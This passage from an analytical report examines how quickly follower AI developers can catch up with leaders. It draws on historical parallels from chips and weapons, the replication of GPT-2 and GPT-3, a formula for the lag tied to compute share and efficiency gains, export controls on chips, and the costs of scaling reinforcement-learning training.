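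Cost could stop a company even when it knew how to make the chips. GlobalFoundries said it abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018 for financial rather than technical reasons. A new factory has to run close to full capacity to pay for itself, and the company did not expect enough customers.

Knowledge matters too. A competitor can photograph a chip layer by layer and still not learn how to make it with few enough defects to be profitable. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC also had to work without the most advanced lithography machines because of export controls. Its 7-nanometre processor appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023, about five years after TSMC's equivalent first appeared in phones.

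The chip industry is the best precedent for a closing window. Copying became harder mainly because each generation needed a more expensive factory, and most companies dropped out when they no longer expected to earn the money back. But this took about two decades, and three companies are still competing.

### Weapons: the limits of stolen plans

Money explains less about the copying of advanced weapons. Levin and colleagues had noticed that guided missiles were very expensive to copy even though patents hardly protected them, and attributed this to the missiles' complexity. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Gilli and Gilli argue more generally that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the imitator can easily acquire the necessary industrial base and the innovator's know-how spreads quickly. They argue that growing complexity has undermined both conditions.

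In 1906 Britain commissioned the Dreadnought, a battleship that made all existing ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. Germany still built a comparable ship within three to five years, helped by Krupp's steel and a strong chemical industry. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shots and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets.

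China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with many advantages that Germany lacked. Its military budget grew about tenfold between 1991 and 2017, it could buy and dismantle foreign equipment, and its hackers stole a great deal of American data. Twenty years later, Gilli and Gilli still judged its aircraft inferior to the American F-22, which entered service in 2005.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them can interfere with others. Three screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such faults is tacit, meaning that people learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down. It is also spread across large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy or a defector could supply only a fraction of what they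 knew.

Even the original maker of a technology can lose the knowledge needed to reproduce it. When the United States tried to make more of a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, few records survived and most of the experienced staff had left. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

Critics accepted much of this but questioned what it showed about China's position. The journal printed an exchange, *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Robert Farley objected that China might trail the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), in The Diplomat, carries the Gillis' reply that a fighter that falls slightly short is still inadequate. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft, and China lagged in engines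 and software as well as stealth.

Both sides are partly right because they measure different things. In *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), MITRE, a non-profit that advises the American government, attributes most of China's current military capabilities to foreign technology, but accepts that the difficulty of copying limits this approach. Imitation brought China close to the frontier but did not let it catch up. Two cases also cannot prove a general trend, particularly when the later one involves one of the most complicated machines ever built.

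### Copying GPT-2 and GPT-3

Language models had been imitated before R1. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, but published the design and explained how it had collected the training text. Six months later two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

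Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates that GPT-2's original training run cost about $43,000. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy therefore saved nothing on computing, although they avoided the research that led OpenAI to the design. The large savings came from waiting. Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672 in July 2024, and in early 2026 he trained an equally capable model in three hours for about $73, nearly 600 times less than the original.

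GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and cost about a hundred times as much to train as GPT-2. The cloud company Lambda estimated the cost at $4.6 million. OpenAI again described the design in detail, but a pair of graduates could no longer afford to replicate the model. The Israeli company AI21 Labs offered customers a model of similar size about 15 months later, and Meta released one, OPT-175B, to researchers after about two years.

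In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier concluded that access to computing was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise. GPT-3's publicized success helped imitators by showing them that an expensive training run was worth trying. Some were also faster than they appeared. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a larger model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, but did not announce it for another year.

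Tacit knowledge can become public if someone who has it chooses to write it down. Meta's engineers gained such knowledge while training OPT-175B, when they had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months as machines failed. They published the logbook of their difficulties, so anyone who attempted a large run after that could learn from their mistakes. Gilli and Gilli describe something similar in the 1910s, when Ford let writers publish the details of its assembly line and other industries took up the method.

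The wait for an openly released equivalent rose and then fell as models became more expensive: six months for GPT-2, about two years for GPT-3, and 16 months for GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive said had cost more than $100 million. Meta ended the wait for a GPT-4 equivalent when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The resources needed for copying grew consistently. Two graduates were enough in 2019, while by 2024 it took one of the richest companies in the world. This record supports Amodei's prediction of fewer imitators better than it supports a prediction of longer lags.

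### What separates the cases

Four things account for most of the differences between these cases.

| Case | Know-how | What the product gives away | Main obstacle for a copier | Pace of the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Mostly simple enough to write down | A good deal | Shipyards and money | Steady improvement |
| F-22 | Tacit, held by large teams | Little | Specialised expertise | Slow |
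| Leading-edge chips | Largely tacit | The circuit but not the process | Cost of the factory | A new generation every two or three years |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Mostly published | Samples of text | Computing | About a year between models |
| o1 | Secret, until DeepSeek published a method of its own | Answers and summaries of the reasoning | A strong base model | Several releases a year |

The leaders' pace matters less than it might seem. The United States stopped building the F-22 in 2011, and the aircraft was still hard to match even though it changed little afterwards. In AI, a fast pace even helps followers, because it makes the leaders' latest work cheaper to repeat. In the model at the start of this section, a follower that has to pay for most of the work itself spends 85 per cent as much as the leader. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, the computing would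 cost half as much after six months, and the follower would spend 45 per cent as much as the leader.

The comparison with a chip factory is also inexact. Gilli and Gilli distinguish between generic requirements, which a country can meet with its ordinary industry, and specific ones, which it has to build up separately for each weapon. In the early twentieth century a carmaker could switch to aircraft engines within a year, so money was almost the only barrier. A data centre is generic in this sense, because its owner can use it for pretraining, RL or serving customers, and a follower can rent one instead of building it. A chip factory is not flexible in this way. High computing costs will therefore exclude developers who cannot raise the money, but a rich newcomer can enter the field much faster than it could in chips or fighter aircraft, unless export controls prevent it from buying or renting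 what it needs.

A model also doesn't have to meet the same standard as a fighter jet. A copy that solves slightly fewer problems than the original is still worth having, particularly at a lower price, while an aircraft with a slightly unreliable engine may kill its pilot. Small errors in a follower's method usually reduce its model's performance without making the whole project fail.

The biggest difference is that software can be copied exactly. A country that captures an F-22 still cannot build a second. A developer that downloads an open-weight model can continue training it without knowing how the original developer solved its engineering problems. It needs enough expertise to improve the model, but much less than it would need to build one from scratch.

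A closed AI model reveals less to a follower than a battleship or a chip does, but its outputs can be used to train another model. In all the older cases, imitation saved the follower part of the cost of discovery (*D*), but the follower still had to pay for its own plant (*P*). Training on a model's outputs, known as distillation, also saves some of the computing, which is AI's equivalent of the plant, so it reduces *P* as well as *D*. None of the 48 products in Mansfield's study could be imitated this way.

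## Falling training costs against growing budgets

Better methods keep reducing the compute a follower needs to train its own model to a given capability, while leaders keep increasing their budgets. How far behind the follower ends up depends on how fast each changes and on how much compute the follower can get compared with the leader.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Compute multipliers compound, so three of 1.2x and one of 2x would together reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 if they combined perfectly. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that training costs were falling about fourfold a year. A 2020 paper from his team had put the figure at 1.68-fold a year, without counting cheaper hardware. He used the fourfold rate to argue that DeepSeek's V3 was not unusual. By his reasoning, a year of normal progress should cut costs about fourfold, and V3 was weaker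 than the American models by roughly another factor of two in compute, so a model that cost an eighth as much as theirs would have been on trend.

Newer estimates run from under threefold to sixtyfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects some of the lower ones, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives another from the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher figure that is also meant to cover later stages of training, such as RL. The highest estimates, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, are based on finding individual models that match earlier ones with less compute.

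| Source | What it tracks | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency vs Capability* | Pretraining compute, 231 models | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
| Price study, in *Efficiency vs Capability* | Price of running open-weight models, hardware gains removed | 3.2x (1.5x to 6.8x) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | Compute and length of task | 3.5x |
| Amodei, January 2025 | A guess at the whole | 4x |
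| Epoch AI | A best guess for all training | 10x (2x to 50x) |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | Models that match earlier ones | Median 10x (2x to 400x) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model yet at each level | Median 16x, weighted mean 60x |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three widely quoted figures, including Amodei's, all imply that costs halve every six to eight months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is for pretraining, another is for the price of running finished models, and Amodei's is a guess. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop being useful too soon to track progress for long. One of Ho's own estimates assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that this could make it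 up to nine times too high.

MIRI's rate should be the most relevant to followers, because it applies to capability levels that someone has already reached. If costs fall sixtyfold a year, waiting six months would cut the cost of a copy almost eightfold, compared with twofold at Amodei's rate. But some of the cheap models that produce such a high rate may have scored well because of distillation or training towards the tests.

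GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3's methods would have to be about a million times more efficient. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the difference. Patel and Han tested this on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared the effect of moving from GPT-2's design to that of the more recent OLMo-2 with the effect of improvements in public training text since 2019, and the better text accounted for most of the gain. This helps followers a great deal, because anyone can download that text.

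### Who benefits from cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, which also helps the leading developer. Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had drawn the same distinction for methods that need less data.

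On Amodei's illustrative curve, $100 million buys a model that solves 60 per cent of coding tasks and $10 million buys one that solves 40 per cent. If methods improve fourfold in a year, while the leader keeps spending $100 million and the follower $10 million, the price of the 60 per cent model falls to $25 million. The leader's new model then solves 72 per cent of tasks and the follower's 52 per cent. The follower reaches 60 per cent after about 20 months, but by then the leader is at 80 per cent, so cheaper training has not narrowed the 20-point gap.

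Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. If there is a ceiling on useful performance, as with reading handwritten digits, the leader stops gaining and followers catch up. But leaders have increased their investment faster than anyone else, and they make many of the discoveries themselves. OpenAI, which had described GPT-2 and GPT-3 openly, published almost nothing about GPT-4's design in 2023. When leaders withhold a method, followers have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows it, or discover it themselves.

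Some methods also work better at large scale, which would give the biggest developers more of the benefit. To investigate this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models of up to 29 million parameters for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), removing modern improvements to see how much extra compute each model needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, the improvements reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold, so savings from different improvements don't simply multiply when combined.

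The researchers then compared the two designs at several sizes. To reach an easy target the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. They extrapolated this trend to the budgets of 2023 and got a total saving of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

- 352-fold from the Transformer;
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training text;
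- 2.6-fold from everything else.

The first two grow with scale. A developer that kept its budget very small would have gained only about 20-fold over the same period, less than it gained from better hardware.

If this is right, much of what looks like steady progress in methods is really a by-product of larger budgets, and a follower gains less by waiting than the usual estimates imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version, in which capability *C* depends on training compute *T* and the quality of methods *A*:

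*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *A* is 100. A leader with 100 units of compute gets a *C* of 10,000, while a follower with 10 units gets 100. The follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but only a hundredth of the capability, and better methods won't help it until it has more compute.

But the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI takes as the frontier in 2024, and they left out better data and RL. The followers that matter here also have perhaps a tenth of the leader's compute rather than a millionth, and they have all used Transformers for years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because they had large budgets. Developers with few chips have a reason to look for methods that suit small budgets.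 DeepSeek's engineering advances in V3 fit this explanation.

### Do diminishing returns bring followers closer?

There is a more optimistic argument for followers in Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They consider a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training, and a leader who starts with the same budget and increases it 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Their measure of performance is loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, which falls with effective compute *C* as

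loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Because the exponent is small, each further reduction needs far more compute than the last. With these numbers, the gap in loss between the leader and the follower grows for about 3.3 years, then shrinks towards zero because the leader has little left to remove and the follower catches up.

In the same model, the follower's lag grows by almost six months every year, even in years when the gap in loss shrinks. The follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold, so the follower takes a year to match the growth the leader achieved in about six months. Both developers end up with nearly the same loss, but the follower reaches it much later.

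The data are mixed on whether real models converge. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the gap between the best models and those that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run had narrowed quickly. But when they used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They also doubt that their argument extends to RL. A model that learns to predict human text approaches a fixed target, whereas RL can teach it skills that the text does not contain.

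Three of the same researchers later co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which found a more general limit. The paper proves that a follower with a slower-growing budget always catches up on a measure with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a maximum, the follower catches up only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm, under mild conditions). The paper gives the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so the difference between a very good model and a slightly better one soon stops mattering. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task alone, and always benefits from a stronger model.

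The argument therefore depends largely on how capability is measured. The capability scales used to estimate the lag have no maximum, and capability on them rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If budgets keep diverging, the gap on these scales will keep growing even as test scores converge.

### A formula for the lag

The formula below is this report's own and deliberately simple. Suppose that the leader's compute grows *s*-fold a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level *g*-fold a year. After *t* years the leader's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, has grown by a factor of (*sg*)^*t*. A follower has a budget share *b*, a fixed fraction of the leader's compute, and learns each new method *d* years late. To find its lag *L*, we look for the time when the leader was where the follower is now:

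(*sg*)^(*t* − *L*) = *b* × *s*^*t* × *g*^(*t* − *d*)

Taking logarithms gives

*L* = [ln(1/*b*) + *d* ln *g*] / ln(*sg*)

The lag does not depend on the date *t*, so a follower that keeps a constant share of the leader's compute stays the same number of months behind, however large the budgets become. With *s* = 3, *g* = 4 and *d* = 0, a follower with 44 per cent of the leader's compute trails by four months, and one with 7 per cent by about thirteen. Each halving of the share adds about 3.3 months to the lag, so the window gradually closes for a follower whose share halves every year. Learning every method six months late also adds about 3.3 months, but that addition does not grow over time.

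The efficiency rate is the most uncertain input, so it is worth varying. These are the lags in months for *s* = 3 and *d* = 0:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 44% share | 29% share | 7% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 13.5 | 29 |
| 2x | 5.5 | 8 | 18 |
| 4x | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 10x | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |

The top row shows the case in which all measured progress comes from scale, so waiting saves nothing. The table includes the middle column because, at fourfold efficiency gains, a follower needs 29 per cent of the leader's compute to stay within six months of the leader.

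The other growth rate, *s*, matters less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold. With *s* = 5 instead of 3, the follower with a 7 per cent share would trail by about eleven months instead of thirteen. The lag is shorter because a faster-growing leader passed the follower's level more recently, even though its lead in effective compute is the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from methods to get about elevenfold a year, close to the twelvefold assumed here.

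### What leaders and followers spend

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power available to five American developers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power). OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI's total had quadrupled in each of the previous two years.

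If each developer's share of training compute matched its share of the chips, the formula would put Anthropic about two months behind OpenAI, Meta three and SpaceXAI five. But Anthropic was not behind. Its Mythos Preview was among the world's strongest models when it appeared in April 2026. Differences in skill and in how companies divide up their chips can outweigh a compute gap of this size.

Not all budgets are diverging, either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion. That is slightly more than its total spending in 2025, which Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates at $9.7 billion, including about $4.1 billion on training.

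Staying close to the leader has become expensive. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, when about half of its compute went to research and training. If that share holds, a follower paying similar prices would need about $7 billion in 2026 to get 29 per cent of OpenAI's research and training compute, up from $2.4 billion in 2025. Amodei's forecast implies this rise in the cost of following. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so they would need money from investors or other business to cover it.

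But leaders cannot outgrow everyone else indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leaders' compute is growing faster than the industry's, so they take a larger share of the world's chips each year. The world's total AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the most recent year. Once leaders can no longer increase their share, their growth must slow to about that rate unless chip production accelerates. Such an acceleration would come on top of AI investment that is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A follower whose compute grows as fast as the industry's would then stop falling further behind.

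### Chips and export controls

Chinese followers cannot simply buy a larger share of compute. Yet DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 4.3 months, less than DeepSeek's chips would suggest. Epoch now estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips would then have given it at most 13 per cent as much compute, for which the formula gives a lag of about ten months. The formula fits the actual lag better if one uses Amodei's earlier guess, from January 2025, that DeepSeek's chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. That gives a lag of 3.3 to 5.3 months.

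Epoch estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate compares two sites rather than two training budgets, so it doesn't show that Chinese developers trail by thirteen months. A developer can use several data centres and rent more abroad, while the owner of a large site may divide it among many customers. SpaceX rents out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

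Horinger still indicates how fast domestic computing can grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the site's construction through satellite images. The site had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, and Epoch expects 141,000 in early 2028. If the leading site's capacity tripled every year until then, Horinger would fall from 7 per cent of that capacity to about 2 per cent. Huawei has other sites, so the national comparison could be more favourable.

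The United States has tightened its rules on chip exports several times. Nvidia made the H800 chip, which DeepSeek used to train V3, to comply with the controls of October 2022, but a year later the government banned its export to China too. Chinese developers could still rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify their end users, and exporters need additional licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule aimed at third-party data centres.

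Reports differ on when the rule takes effect. Tang says it applies immediately, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November, and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives 90 days. Whichever is right, the rule is too recent to have affected a model now on sale. It could have a large effect on a company that depends on rented chips, such as Moonshot. A company that lost half its compute would fall about 3.3 months further behind.

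There is good evidence that the controls restrict Chinese developers' compute. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called "the embargo on high-end chips" the company's main constraint. Huawei cannot yet make up the shortfall. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory should rise from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China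 in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Other evidence suggests a softer limit. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable, but will use Chinese chips despite the extra cost when they have no choice. Smuggling and foreign rentals make China's total compute hard to establish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government cannot know how China uses its compute unless data centres have to identify their customers.

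### Why followers are closer than their budgets suggest

If a leading Chinese developer had 7 per cent of the leader's training compute, the formula would put it thirteen months behind. Epoch AI measured a lag of four months for open-weight models in the first half of 2026, and CAISI measured eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A follower relying on spending alone would need 44 per cent of the leader's compute to be four months behind, or 19 per cent to be eight months behind. Either the 7 per cent figure is wrong, or something else is helping as much as multiplying the developer's compute by 2.7 to 6.3 would.

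Part of the difference may come from how developers use their chips. A leader with hundreds of millions of customers uses much of its compute to serve them. If a follower devotes 80 per cent of its chips to research and training and the leader devotes 50 per cent, a follower with 7 per cent as many chips as the leader has 11 per cent as much compute for research and training, and the lag falls from thirteen months to between ten and eleven. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments rather than final training runs. A follower can skip many of those experiments and put more of its compute into the final model.

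Methods may be improving faster than fourfold a year. With a tenfold gain a year and the 11 per cent share, the modelled lag is just under eight months, almost exactly what CAISI found. These two plausible changes to the assumptions can therefore explain the longer observed lag. They cannot explain the shorter one of four months, though that lag is short partly because it was measured on familiar public tests.

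Distillation may also explain why Chinese models have closed in on American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that an American official told Reuters industrial-scale distillation was the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The formula cannot be used to tell which account is right, because a tenfold efficiency gain may itself include the benefits of distillation.

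It also treats all training compute as interchangeable, whether it is used for pretraining or RL. Most of the efficiency estimates describe pretraining, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data to estimate a trend for the later stages.

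## What it costs to scale reasoning training

Amodei expected the RL stage used to train R1 to become unaffordable as budgets for it rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Most of an RL budget is spent on generating text during training.

### One training step

The budget for each RL step has to cover generating attempts, grading them and updating the model. Wilhelm (2026) points out in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that a larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget pays for fewer attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used batches of 48 questions with 16 attempts at each in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Each attempt could run to 14,336 tokens, so a single step could produce up to about 11 million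 tokens.

Generating attempts can take more chip time than training on them, even though it takes fewer operations. For a model with *P* parameters, writing a token takes about 2*P* operations and training on it about 6*P*, according to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). But chips can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once, whereas they have to write a new attempt one token at a time, reading the model's weights from memory each time, and they spend much of that time waiting for memory. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes that chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed in training and less in generation. If they reached 5 per cent in generation (an invented figure), generation would take 2/0.05 = 40 units of chip time and training 6/0.4 = 15, so generation would account for 73 per cent of the total.

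Training on longer tasks costs more. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million attempts during its training, which cost $202,000, or about 4 cents per attempt. If each attempt had been a hundred times as long, the run would have cost about $20 million, even at the same price per token. Agents also have to run programs and wait for the results. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that the agent's work takes most of each trial's time. Setting up the isolated computer and checking the result take little time on average but are occasionally very slow.

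Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that the model also learns less per token from a long task. During pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information, because it can compare its prediction with the word that actually came next. An attempt marked right or wrong gives at most one bit, however long it is. Khatri and colleagues' 11 million tokens could therefore provide no more than 768 bits, whereas pretraining on as much text would provide about 33 million. An attempt yields a full bit on average only when the model succeeds half the time. When it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the average is 0.08 bits.

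These are upper limits on what the model can learn, and Ord accepts that they may matter less than they seem to. Knowing whether a solution works is usually more valuable than knowing the next word of a random web page, and graders can give partial credit. But each verdict costs developers about a hundred times as much when they move from mathematics questions to tasks that take a million tokens.

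### Spending since R1

Leading developers rarely publish their RL budgets, so the record is patchy:

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | 147,000 chip-hours ($294,000) | 5.5% |
| o3, April 2025 | 10 times o1's | Probably much less than 100% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 10 times Grok 3's (perhaps $200 million) | About 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | Perhaps $530,000 or more | Over 10% |

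R1's RL was already a large increase over V3's post-training (everything after pretraining), which used only 5,000 of V3's 2.79 million chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). An early outside estimate in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* put the cost of R1's RL at about $1 million. That is more than three times DeepSeek's own figure, which leaves out its preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

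The figure for o3 comes from a chart OpenAI showed at the model's launch. In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the chart refers to RL compute. xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips and had made training six times as efficient. Palazzolo reports the tenfold increase over Grok 3 in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

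The $200 million is a rough calculation from Epoch's figures. V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations and $6 million to train, while the largest training runs of early 2025 took more than 10^26 operations. At V3's price per operation, RL on that scale would cost at least $200 million, nearly 700 times as much as R1's RL. But Grok 4 may have been unusual. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said the company's cluster gave it ten times more RL compute than any rival model had received. If he was right, the other leading labs were still spending tens of millions of dollars or less on RL.

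DeepSeek increased its RL much more slowly. It spent more than 10 per cent as much on V3.2's post-training as on its pretraining, and thought open-weight models in general received too little compute at this stage, according to Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us*. V3.2 is the same size as V3, so if it cost as much to pretrain, 10 per cent would be about $530,000. The larger V4 Pro, which followed in April 2026, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That implies about three times V3's pretraining compute, a tenth of which would cost about $1.6 million at V3's price per unit of compute. DeepSeek may have spent several times these minimums, but that would still be far below $200 million.

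A model's performance is weak evidence of how much RL went into it. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, and Epoch calculates that its RL used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the pretraining of its original base model. But Nvidia had first trained it on R1's written solutions.

### Where the returns flatten

Amodei's forecast requires reasoning to keep improving as RL budgets grow. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested this with more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics questions, and found that its success rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve:

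*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the success rate before RL, *A* is the ceiling it approaches, *C* is the compute used so far, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, which took 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

For their best recipe, *B* was about 2, so the formula gives 50 per cent of the possible gain at *C*mid, 80 per cent at twice that compute, 94 per cent at four times and 99 per cent at ten times. A developer that kept multiplying its compute budget by ten would soon gain almost nothing from each increase.

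But the curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of questions, and developers can change both. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much RL compute. Allowing attempts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect. All of these changes cost money, so developers can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on RL even though any one curve flattens early.

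Other improvements cost almost nothing. Running the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent in one comparison. The Chinese company MiniMax had already published this fix and the formula for updating the model that Khatri and colleagues adopted. Anyone can now use the combined recipe, which particularly helps followers with few chips, because some methods that looked best in small experiments did worse in large ones that they could not have run themselves.

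It is also unclear whether RL should take a growing share of the training budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for RL rose from about 20 to 28 per cent as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. In the mathematical study *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls, while pretraining always gets the most. Neither result is a reliable guide to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger than those in the first study. Still, if RL works better on a larger base model, leading labs have a reason to return to expensive pretraining. scaling01 mentions a rumour that Mythos Preview has 10 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it, has 2.8 trillion.

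### How long RL could outgrow the rest of training

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. At that rate, it would match the compute of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. It could then grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year. Grok 4 seems to have reached that point within months.

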